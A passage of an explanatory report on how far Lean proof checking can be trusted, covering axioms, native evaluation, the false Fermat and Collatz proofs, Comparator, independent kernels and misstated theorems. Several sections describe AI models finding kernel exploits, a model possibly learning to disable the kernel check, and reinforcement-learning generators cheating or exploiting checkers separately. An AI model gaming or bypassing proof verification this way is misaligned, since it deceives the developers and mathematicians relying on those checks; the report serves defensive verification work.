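That can be difficult, because an axiom that looks reasonable may contradict the standard ones. The manual gives an example from programming theory. In some languages, a function that works on lists of every type can't inspect the elements. It can only reorder, drop or repeat them, so converting the elements before applying the function gives the same result as converting them afterwards. Adding this principle to Lean as an axiom leads to a contradiction. By the law of the excluded middle, there is a function that returns the empty list if the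 elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. If a list has one element that isn't a number, converting that element to 42 before applying the function gives the empty list, while converting it afterwards gives a list containing 42.

A user can assume an unproved claim, such as the Riemann hypothesis, without adding an axiom by making the claim a hypothesis of the theorem. The theorem then has the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then ...", so anyone who reads the statement sees the assumption.

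A library update can also introduce axioms by changing the proof of a lemma that a project uses. Lean users can detect this by storing the expected axiom list in the file, so that Lean reports an error if the list changes.

### Native evaluation

A proof sometimes needs a long calculation, such as checking that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The kernel can calculate by unfolding definitions, but it is slow and gets stuck on some functions whose evaluation requires simplifying proofs. *Native evaluation* avoids both problems by compiling the calculation, which removes the proofs, and running it as an ordinary program. The tactic `native_decide` does this and assumes the answer is right.

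Using compiled computation in a Lean proof adds the compiler to the trusted base. It also adds handwritten code, because a library author can attach a faster replacement to a function. The compiler uses the replacement, while the kernel uses the original definition, and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. If they disagree on even one input, a proof can combine the two answers into a contradiction.

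How much this matters depends on who chooses the calculation. The tactic `bv_decide` proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver produces a certificate, which compiled Lean code then checks, so users have to trust the checking code but not the solver. The Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and the developers have vetted it. With `native_decide`, the author of the file chooses what to run, and an error in any replacement function in any imported library could compromise the proof. A language model that makes thousands of attempts may come across such an error.

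Until this year, a single general axiom covered all native evaluation. It stated, roughly, that any answer the compiled program gives is correct. The kernel ran the compiled code while checking the proof. A companion axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, had no mathematical content and existed only to appear in the printed list of axioms.

*Lean 4.29.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for the version released on 27 March, describes the replacement, which adds one axiom per computation. Breitner (2026) explained in the forum announcement *Heads up* that the tactic now runs the computation itself and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom asserting that one result. In Breitner's example, `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` replaces the two general axioms in the printed list. In Weaver's terms, the change replaces an advance affirmation of every answer the compiler might give with a separate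 endorsement of each answer.

The compiler is still in the trusted base, but a reader can now see which results the proof takes from it and perhaps confirm them another way. The sum above, for instance, is 1,000 × 1,001 / 2. Independent checkers could not check the old proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. With the new axioms, they can check everything except the asserted results.

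The change creates two risks for acceptance tests. First, a test that looks for `Lean.trustCompiler` by name will no longer find it in proofs that use these tactics. The manual's June 2026 edition could mislead people because its instructions for reading an axiom list still give the old name, and the new axioms appear only in a closing paragraph. A test that permits only the three standard axioms works under both systems. Second, a test that permits native evaluation by looking for `_native` in a name could accept an axiom that the submission itself declared under a similar name. The name is not evidence that anyone ran a computation.

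### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a very short Lean "proof" of it. According to the company's article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the editor showed the usual blue tick marks beside the theorem in Lean 4.33.1. Anthropic had previously announced a genuine formalization of 13 million lines.

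The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. If the starting position was extremely large, the function's definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the extracted part was empty, while native evaluation added an axiom implying that it was not. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from this contradiction.

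The false proof exploited the assumption that a function's compiled code agrees with its definition. The kernel worked correctly, because the theorem follows from the axioms, but one of those axioms was false. Trail of Bits also stresses that this was not a kernel soundness issue. The first repair addressed a memory-safety problem, which suggests the mistake was in hand-written low-level code rather than in the compiler's translation of the definition.

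The printed axiom list exposes the problem. For the theorem, which Trail of Bits named `flt`, it has four entries:

```
propext
Classical.choice
Quot.sound
flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1
```

The first three entries are the standard axioms. There is no `sorryAx`, so the proof has no gaps. The last entry shows that somewhere in the proof of `flt`, the tactic `native_decide` ran a computation and added its result as an axiom. Control-clicking the entry's name in the editor leads to the place where the tactic was used. The claim there is about strings, which have no obvious place in a proof about whole numbers. Evaluating the same expression without the compiler gives the opposite answer.

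Rerunning the kernel on the saved proof would not by itself expose the fault, because the kernel would accept the false axiom again. An acceptance test that permits only the standard axioms rejects the proof, even if nobody knows about the string function.

Trail of Bits found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and another contributor removed the remaining discrepancy five days later. Other replacement functions may contain similar mistakes, and language models are evidently good at finding them.

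### Skipping the kernel and changing the statement

A clean axiom list is reassuring only if the kernel has checked the theorem. Lean has a debugging option that turns off this check. Developers can use it while investigating a problem, but there is no legitimate reason to use it in a finished proof. With the check off, the elaborator and every tactic in the proof become part of the trusted base, because nothing checks the terms they produce. The axiom list may still look normal, since a wrong proof term need not mention any unusual axiom. Running the kernel on the saved file reveals the problem.

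In the forum thread *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) describes how a model could learn to use this option. If the model receives feedback that its tactics worked but the kernel rejected the result, it may disable the kernel. Rute adds that developers might not notice if the model did this only rarely.

Metaprograms that add unchecked theorems have the same effect, and a second run of the kernel is again the remedy. Lean allows metaprograms because tactics and notation depend on them, and Mathlib would hardly be readable without its own notation. The second run must happen in a separate process, because a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel can interfere with it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announces the fix for a kernel bug of this kind and points out that malicious metaprograms running in the kernel's process already had more direct ways to get bad proofs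 accepted.

A metaprogram or new notation can change how Lean interprets a theorem's statement. Only a comparison with a trusted copy will detect the change, which neither the axiom list nor a second run of the kernel reveals. Some independent checkers can also print the expanded statement, without the file's own notation, for a person to read.

Metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file, can also read and change other files on the computer, including the trusted copy of the statement and the tools that check the proof. If they change either of these, later checks on that computer provide little assurance. The remedy is to compile the file in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can change.

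### The manual's sequence of checks

The manual arranges the available checks in order of strength. Each one adds to the protection of those before it.

| Check | What it adds | What people still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor, or a build without errors or warnings | Catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics; shows when Lean has finished checking | The statement is right; library authors are honest and stated their theorems correctly; the proof uses no false axiom |
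| Printed axioms | Catches gaps in earlier theorems, added axioms and native evaluation | The statement is right; library authors are honest |
| lean4checker, which runs the kernel again on the saved files | Catches theorems that metaprograms added unchecked, and Lean's own errors in keeping track of declarations | No code changed the meaning of the statement, damaged the computer or forged the saved files |
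| Comparator with independent checkers | Catches deliberately deceptive proofs, and bugs that only some of the checkers have | Lean's logic is sound; the trusted copy of the statement is right; Comparator and its sandbox work; no bug affects every checker |

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed the editor check because the first assumption about axioms failed. The `apply?` fault shows another limit of that check, since a build without warnings gave little assurance in a version of Lean that could lose the warning. The manual recommends running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes, and treats Comparator as the gold standard.

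The manual should be clearer about which check a language model's proof needs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and only Comparator is meant to withstand malice. But it also describes Comparator as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, markets for proofs, and unaligned AI. Taken literally, the grouping means that every proof from a model needs Comparator unless somebody has read it. That seems right for any result that people will rely on. If someone uses a model to fill in a routine lemma and then reads the ten lines it wrote, printing the axioms and running lean4checker should be enough.

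### SafeVerify and Comparator

Both tools compare a submission with a reference file that contains the trusted statements. SafeVerify, an independent project, came first. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, its users include a marketplace that offers bounties for proofs of chosen theorems.

SafeVerify takes the compiled reference and submission files and runs the kernel on everything they declare. It then checks that the submission contains each theorem in the reference file, with the same name and expanded statement. Definitions must match too, unless the reference version contains a `sorry` for the submission to fill in. SafeVerify also rejects any axiom beyond the standard three, so proofs that use `native_decide` fail, though a separate tool can try to replace the native step with an explicit proof first.

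If a finished function g in the reference file calls an unfinished function f, then g also depends on the `sorry`, so the rule about definitions means SafeVerify lets the submission change g as well as f. Whoever writes the reference file has to notice this and restructure the file if g should stay fixed.

SafeVerify doesn't run the kernel on imported libraries unless someone modifies it. It also doesn't look for replacement functions, which matter if someone intends to run the verified program. It starts from compiled files, so users have to sandbox the compilation themselves.

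Days after the discovery of the `apply?` fault in May 2025, Rute proposed a tool of this kind with official support. Rute was willing to let it reject a few valid proofs that it couldn't handle, but it should never accept an invalid one. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organization that develops Lean, later built Comparator. Reservoir's *Comparator* sets out how it works:

1. Comparator compiles the reference file and the submission separately, each in a sandbox.
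2. It exports both results to a plain format, again in a sandbox. Lean's own saved files load straight into a program's memory, so a forged file could attack whatever program opened it. Comparator never opens them directly.
3. It compares the target theorems, along with every definition that their statements depend on. The match has to be literal, so two statements that merely reduce to the same thing do not count.
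4. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms. The user chooses the list, which normally contains the standard three.
5. It runs the kernel on the whole submission, including everything it imports. It can also run nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, said in Rute's thread that the comparison and the checks after it took only 176 lines of code in the October 2025 version. The remaining steps protect those lines from the submission.

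The guarantee holds only if the user follows certain rules. For example, the submission must not have been compiled on the same computer before, because compiling it could have altered the reference file. Users must also trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox had a known weakness that required an additional safeguard on versions of Linux before 7.1. Comparator also depends on the checkers it runs, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that this version fixed three soundness errors in the kernel.

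When a task requires the submission to include an answer, Comparator can't determine whether that answer is acceptable. The answer may only restate the question, as could the candidate answers for AlphaProof's contest problems. If the task is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to True or to False, someone can submit the hypothesis itself as the answer and pass every check. The developers therefore require an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every such task.

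### Strict checks during training

Böving reported that Comparator took about 20 seconds on a single processor core to check one recent proof that used Mathlib. That is fast enough for a result that someone wants to announce. Böving thought reinforcement learning would need checks that take a second or less, and another forum member, Jannis Limperg, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle during the checks.

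Checking the 8,192 proofs in one round of DeepSeek's training would take about 45 core-hours at 20 seconds each. A thousand cores working in parallel could finish in under three minutes. Rute also pointed out that only proofs that compile need the full check. If one proof in ten compiles, the total falls to about 4.6 core-hours per round. Over thousands of rounds, that is still a lot of compute, but it is feasible.

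A faster method is for the tool to trust Mathlib, treating each of its theorems as a permitted axiom instead of rechecking its proof. This carries little risk if the copy of Mathlib comes from a reliable source and the submission can't alter it. Böving nevertheless opposed adding a fast mode to Comparator, because people would no longer know what it meant for a proof to pass. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

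Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a fast checker, says that the tool trusts Lean's environment and that a creative adversary could get an invalid proof past it. Axiom Math refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation. Proofs from a model in training are untrusted code, even if nobody designed the model to deceive. A reasonable compromise is to use a fast checker for most of the reward and run Comparator on a random sample of the accepted proofs and on every accepted proof of a problem the model had not solved before.

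### An acceptance policy in practice

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, apply rules like these to control engineering. Their system prompts a language model for a mathematical certificate that a machine such as a robot will remain stable or safe. In one example, the machine's state is a point in the plane that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a certain disc around (2, 2). The model proposed a control rule and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside. If the function is increasing whenever it equals zero, the state can't leave the circle and so never reaches the disc.

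The certificate is valid if four conditions hold. Cao and colleagues first sent each one to SMT solvers, programs that decide whether formulas involving arithmetic can be true. The solvers verified three. The fourth, about the function increasing on the circle, contained a cosine. Only one solver could handle it, and it reached its 30-second time limit without an answer, so they used Lean for that condition.

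The acceptance policy for Lean has three parts:

- The system writes the definitions, assumptions and theorem statement, and the model may write only the proof.
- The proof must not contain `sorry` or any other placeholder.
- The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms.

The model's first two attempts failed, one because it cited a lemma that doesn't exist under that name. The third passed. If the statement weren't fixed, a model could make the proof easier by adding an assumption, such as that the machine never reaches the circle. The axiom rule also excludes native evaluation, so a trick like the one with the string function would fail. These three rules alone would not exclude a proof containing code that adds an unchecked theorem, so a policy of this kind should also require rerunning the kernel in a separate process.

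Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, including 22 that the SMT solvers could not have completed alone. But the policy covers only the conditions that go to Lean. For the others, the system accepts a solver's result that no counterexample exists, without a proof that the kernel can check. In the example, the claim that the machine is safe therefore depends on Lean, two solvers, and the software that translated the conditions for them. If a solver were wrong about one of the other three conditions, the axiom list for the fourth would not show it.

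## Errors in the kernel and what independent checkers add

Every strict acceptance test ends by running the kernel, so none helps if the kernel accepts a wrong proof. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the Lean developers fixed eight faults, in the kernel or close to it, that could have let someone prove a false theorem. Language models helped people find at least five of these faults.

### Logic, kernel and surrounding software

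A kernel may accept a false theorem because the logic itself is inconsistent. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types that included itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from this. More careful checking doesn't help, because every correct checker for those rules will accept the contradiction, so the rules themselves have to change. Lean blocks Girard's argument by arranging its types in levels, so that no type contains itself.

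Even if the rules are fine, a programming error in the kernel may make it accept a step that they forbid. This is a *kernel bug*, and a second checker that someone else wrote from the same rules may well reject the step.

Finally, the fault may be in the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited a faulty string function, and the kernel correctly checked a proof that rested on a false axiom. Other faults can make the kernel itself go wrong, because it depends on memory and on a library for arithmetic with large numbers.

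Lean 4 has had both kernel bugs and faults in the surrounding software. None of the 2026 cases showed that its logic is inconsistent.

### From March to July 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to search several proof checkers for proofs of `False`. `False` is Lean's standard contradiction, so a proof of it yields a proof of anything. Stérin reported seven in Rocq, one in Lean4Lean, and two in nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. The search found none in Lean's official kernel. De Moura replied that the defence against such bugs is to have many independent kernels.

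The official kernel's clean result was misleading, because the kernel already had a soundness bug when Stérin searched. The bug became known in July, and Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected.

Patrick Hulin had already found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to reject certain definitions that still contained temporary variables, which should exist only while Lean is processing an expression. The Lean Language Reference dates the repair, in version 4.32.1, to 22 July. The bug did not affect Comparator, because a malformed definition of this kind does not survive the export to a plain file.

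### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians have failed to settle it for most of a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and its list of axioms was empty. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that two unrelated bugs were responsible.

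The bug in the official kernel involved *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. It is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as with a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type for "list of trees". Some types also take an argument that their elements never use. The kernel dropped this unused argument when it generated the auxiliary type, and never checked that the argument made sense. A nonsensical argument there was enough to derive `False`.

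Such a definition causes an error in an ordinary Lean file, because the elaborator checks the argument. But a metaprogram can bypass the elaborator and send the definition straight to the kernel. The untrusted elaborator was therefore doing a check that the trusted kernel left out. Comparator alone gave no protection, because this bad definition survives the export and Comparator then passes it to the same faulty kernel.

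nanoda did check the unused argument. Its own bug was that it did not verify the name of the type when an expression extracted a field from a structure. The disproof placed an expression of this kind exactly where the official kernel never looked. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file.

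Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour later. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) are also dated 28 July and recommend upgrading nanoda as well. Brossard's advisory of 2 August states that no stable release contained the fix, which conflicts with those notes.

The file got past nanoda only because of a second flaw, separate from the official kernel's, in a version of nanoda that was already out of date. It is therefore misleading for Brossard to treat the case as evidence that rechecking with an independent checker was not sufficient against the official kernel's flaw.

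The bug is listed in the United States government's database of software vulnerabilities, under NIST's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*. The company VulnCheck rated it 6.8 out of 10, or medium, while Brossard calculated 7.1, or high. Both scores take into account that the victim has to build or check a malicious project. Most programmers rarely do this, but a team that trains a generator routinely checks untrusted files.

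### The August fixes

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and its surroundings. They include the two July repairs and fixes for three more soundness bugs. One of these bugs could also let a false theorem past Comparator unless nanoda ran too. Another change addresses a possible soundness problem, and the other six don't fix any known soundness problem. The developers evidently strengthened the code around the faults as well as repairing them.

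Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August 2026, repaired three more faults. According to The Lean Language Reference, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. The September notes for version 4.34.0 describe these same three faults.

One fault was in the test for definitional equality. This test is supposed never to accept unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it would then accept that A equals C, even where a direct test would have failed. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests had run before it, and a carefully built file could use this to make two parts of a definition disagree. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits. The independent checker nanoda rejects both, and the official kernel now stores each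 result separately.

Another bug was in how the kernel recognizes propositions. One can prove "there is a number" by giving 0 or by giving 1, and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. If the number could be extracted from the proof, 0 = 1 would follow, so the kernel has to identify proofs and block this extraction. In some cases its calculation got stuck, and it treated the expression as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The Lean developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have this bug.

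The last of the three was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. The runtime counts how many places refer to each object and frees the memory when the count falls to zero. The counter was a signed 32-bit number, so it overflowed after about 2.1 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could make the official kernel use memory it had already freed and turn this into a proof of `False`.

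Version 4.33.1 also requires a newer release of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because older releases could give wrong results in rare cases. The portable Linux versions of Lean had been using one of those. The notes contain no report of anyone proving `False` this way.

Triggering the faults in Selsam's three reports required deliberately constructed input. Someone who writes ordinary Lean proofs is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The danger is greater with unreviewed proofs from language models, which the Lean Language Reference groups with malicious proofs.

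The four best-described faults show how unevenly a second checker helps:

| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in nested types | Free of this bug; an old version accepted the Collatz file through another | Same bug |
| Stored comparisons | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Unrecognized propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed free of the bug |
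| Overflowing counter | Unaffected | Written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime |

Lean4Lean shares the bug in nested types because Carneiro adapted this part from the official kernel. The Arena page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the checker as "not really an independent implementation". But nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust, shared the mistake about propositions, which Lean4Lean apparently avoided. People who implement the same subtle rule can make the same mistake without seeing each other's code.

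### How much protection a second checker gives

Suppose the official kernel wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 invalid proofs that a generator produces, and a second checker has the same error rate. These figures are only for illustration and are probably far too high for either program. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that an invalid proof passes both is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

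Shared errors quickly spoil this result. Let a and b be the two error rates, and let s be the share of the first checker's errors that the second one has copied or repeated. An invalid proof then passes both with probability

a × (s + (1 − s) × b).

With a and b at one in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of errors in common, s | Chance that an invalid proof passes both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
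| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90%, as with largely ported code | 1 in 1,100 |

If the two checkers share even 1 per cent of their errors, a joint failure is eleven times as likely as if they shared none. At 90 per cent, the second checker adds almost nothing. nanoda shared one of the four faults in the earlier table. Four cases, which people found by deliberately looking for faults, are too few to estimate s, but they give no reason to treat it as zero.

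A targeted search does even more damage. Both checkers are public, so a searcher can look for a fault in each one separately instead of waiting for a single proof that happens to defeat both. If each fault takes 1,000 attempts on average, finding both takes 2,000 attempts, because the attempts add, rather than the million that the simple calculation gets by multiplying them. With five checkers, it takes 5,000 attempts rather than 10¹⁵.

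The searcher still has to combine the faults in one file. This was possible in the Collatz case because the official kernel ignored the part of the file that triggered nanoda's bug. In other cases, the part that exploits a bug in one checker may cause another to reject the file, so the figure of 2,000 is the searcher's best case.

It is unclear how deliberate the combination of the two bugs was. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks their timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models able to find them had just become available. If the model had seen the report, or if Breitner is right, the two discoveries would have a common cause, and the calculation that assumes unrelated errors would not apply.

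Multiplying probabilities does apply to a different question, which is whether every checker has a fault that the searcher can find. If each checker has a 20 per cent chance of having such a fault, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that all of them do is 4 per cent for two checkers and 0.03 per cent for five. This is a good argument for using diverse checkers. However, the 20 per cent depends on the searcher. If a better model raises it to 80 per cent, the chance becomes 64 per cent for two checkers and 33 per cent for five, so a set of checkers that was nearly impossible to defeat last year may offer little protection against a new model.

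Developers can make better use of a second checker by investigating its disagreements with the first. If the checkers' errors are unrelated and occur at the rates above, exactly one checker will accept about 2,000 invalid proofs for every one that both accept, so developers should get plenty of warning. If the checkers share 20 per cent of their errors, the ratio falls to about eight to one. In a presentation published in June, Lean (2026) made the general point that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

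In reinforcement learning, a disagreement between two checkers can easily go unnoticed if the proof is simply given a reward of 0. The developers should stop and inspect the proof instead. They should also show the generator only a joint verdict. If it gets a partial reward for passing one checker, it can learn to exploit each checker's faults separately. With a joint verdict, it has to get past both at once, unless it is an agent that can run the checkers itself.

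### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of exported proofs. In February 2026, Breitner wrote in Rute's forum thread that it had five checkers, three of them serious and complete: the official kernel, Lean4Lean and nanoda. By the end of November it had 36 entries, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL, Solidity, x86 assembly and the typesetting language TeX.

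The November tests consist of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 unusual cases where either verdict is acceptable. The ranking compares checkers first on wrongly accepted proofs, which are the dangerous errors, then on wrongly rejected ones, and then on speed. A checker may decline a test that uses features it doesn't support, and a crash or a timeout also counts as declining.

Fifteen entries in the Lean Kernel Arena rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Eleven of those, including version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, also accepted all 150 valid ones. Lean4Lean rejected every invalid proof but also seven valid ones. According to the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda handled all 97 invalid proofs correctly and declined two valid ones. But the Arena records any failure of nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer.

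Checking Mathlib took the official kernel 33.7 minutes of processor time and nanoda 16 minutes. The fastest checker, nano-lean, took 63 seconds, and the three fastest together took less than four minutes. Processor time is therefore a poor reason to rely on one checker for an important result. The repaired kernel accepts the Arena's copy of Mathlib, so none of the theorems in that copy depends on the loopholes that the developers have closed.

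The 36 entries amount to far fewer independent checkers. Two are versions of the official kernel. The entries kefir and kefir-wasm have the same version number, as do pestka and pestka-wasm. An entry from June, *Checker "sonanoda"*, was a copy of nanoda with one shortcut added. A copy is likely to have the same faults as the original.

Entries with different origins have also failed the same test. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. If these were spread at random over the 97 tests, a typical test would have none or one, but six entries failed the same test on nested types. Two pairs among the six have related names, so there may be only four separate projects, but these are in Rust, C++, Lean and Vow. *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, written by the Vow entry's developer, describes the entry as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts",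 but the November results show two wrong acceptances for that same version.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The tests cover faults that somebody has already thought of, and anyone can download them and correct a checker until it passes. They are not a random sample of possible attacks, so we can't estimate an error rate from 97 correct rejections. In June the sonanoda page listed only 49 invalid tests, so a checker with a perfect score at that time had not been tested on about half of the invalid tests that the Arena used in November.

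The Arena includes the 30 tests without a required verdict because they are not known to matter for soundness, and the best checkers disagree on several of them. Calling something a kernel bug requires an agreed version of the rules to compare the program with. So if somebody derived `False` from one of these tests, the Lean developers would first have to decide whether the program or the logic was at fault.

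### More kernels or a smaller kernel

De Moura expects more bugs, saying in Brossard's account of the Collatz case that "This is going to keep happening." He wants to fix bugs quickly and have many separate kernels, and the Lean FRO has promised to invest in tests and new checkers. In the postmortem, he argues that independent checking still works because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. His argument holds for people who keep both programs up to date.

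After a kernel fault is repaired, anyone can run a saved proof through the repaired kernel to find out whether it still passes. This gives quick repair an advantage it lacks in most security work, where a fix can't undo earlier harm such as a stolen password. Brossard recommends rechecking existing proofs this way in security-critical projects. However, repair starts only when someone reports the fault, so a person who finds one and keeps quiet can go on using it.

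In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, responds to the Collatz case by objecting that kernels such as Lean's do too much, though he grants that a "new and monstrous bug" could turn up in Isabelle tomorrow. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones, and generates further rules for each new type. In HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, code outside the kernel builds such types out of more basic ones and proves that they behave as intended. A mistake in that code makes the proof fail instead of letting a false theorem through.

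In an Isabelle mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, one participant says that HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and that most other kernels in its family are a few thousand. A person could read 500 lines in an afternoon but would need longer to understand them.

The 2026 record supports Paulson's point about inductive types. The Collatz file relied on a missing check in the code for nested types, and another of the soundness bugs fixed in August was in the same code. The exploit for the stored comparisons used the rules that the kernel generates for an inductive type. A kernel without code for inductive types could not have had these particular bugs.

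A small kernel does not guarantee soundness, though. Kubota describes the inconsistency that Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found in Isabelle/HOL in 2015 as a flaw in the logical kernel, not merely a technical trick. The inconsistency came from how Isabelle checked definitions for circularity. Lean's larger kernel also has practical benefits, since it can carry out computations itself and produces proof objects that other programs can check. Paulson's alternative would require extensive rebuilding.

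Breitner is developing lean-inductive-models, which combines the two approaches. It translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks the result, so Lean can keep its convenient definitions while a checker with fewer rules examines them. It rejects both of the OpenAI agent's exploits for the stored comparisons. This seems more promising than another checker that reimplements the official kernel's rules in a new language, because it removes the difficult code instead of rewriting it.

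Paulson has also argued for proofs that people can read. In a mailing-list thread with Makarius, he presents them as a complement to kernels and separate checkers. A mathematician who can follow a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without relying on any program. A mathematician reading the Collatz disproof would have rejected it at once, because it contained no mathematical idea about the Collatz procedure. Few people will read a generated proof with millions of lines this way.

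### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two specialists made a public bet about whether people would notice a false proof in time. One is a researcher in formal methods and computer security, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

- it claims a significant result and passes Comparator;
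- at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it;
- even so, at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers that it is flawed.

The flaw can be a subtle misstatement of the theorem or an exploit of any weakness in Lean. The loser pays $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

The researcher argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Such cheating may already have happened, since outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found kernel bugs on request or while optimizing for a reward. Models are also improving quickly, and people are bad at spotting hidden tricks in code.

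The metaprogrammer agrees with much of this and expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but disagrees about detection, because exploits tend to be brittle and Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. When someone prints the bad Collatz definition as ordinary source code and runs it again, the elaborator reports an error. Experts can automate that test for every definition in a project. They can also search the source for the few commands that let a metaprogram interfere with Lean, and examine Comparator's exported file without running any of the submission's code. The metaprogrammer worries most about a small exploit buried in an enormous project.

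The Collatz file came fairly close to meeting the conditions. It was made with AI assistance, and the bug could get a false theorem past Comparator. Gopinathan's report came three days after Kumar's publication, but these dates don't show how long experts had been looking. The researcher concedes that the people who reviewed the file, and Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

The bet can't measure the worst outcome, a false proof that nobody exposes. If the year ends without a qualifying case, there may have been no false proof, or the experts may have missed one.

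The metaprogrammer seems to have the better case on kernel exploits, because an exploit needs something malformed that one of many inspections can find. A subtly misstated theorem contains nothing malformed, so every checker will correctly accept its proof. The metaprogrammer admits having thought less about such attacks. If the researcher wins, the reason is more likely to be a misstated theorem than a kernel exploit.

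## When the formal statement is not the one intended

A theorem can pass every check described so far and still not be the one someone meant to prove. The kernel cannot detect this mismatch, because the intended claim exists only in ordinary language or in someone's mind. Someone could write the intended claim in Lean and have the kernel compare the two versions, but the second version may also differ from what the person meant. A language model can compare Lean code with an English sentence, but its judgment is not a proof, and the sentence may be badly worded. Eventually a person has to read a statement and decide that it is the right one.

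### Four kinds of mismatch

Imagine that somebody had written the intended claim in Lean perfectly. The actual formal statement could differ from it in these ways:

| Mismatch | How the formal statement relates to the intended claim | What a proof of it shows | What a disproof of it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | It follows from the intended claim, but not the other way round | The intended claim may still be false | The intended claim is false |
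| Too strong | The intended claim follows from it, but not the other way round | The intended claim is true | The intended claim may still be true |
| Vacuous | Its hypotheses contradict each other, so it is true whatever its conclusion | Nothing about the intended claim | No disproof exists |
| Different object | A symbol or definition has another meaning, so there is no fixed relation | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing |

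The benchmark audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues contains examples of each. A 1983 IMO problem asks contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and to determine when equality holds. The formal statement in some versions of miniF2F is too weak because it includes only the inequality, so a model can "solve" the problem by doing half of it.

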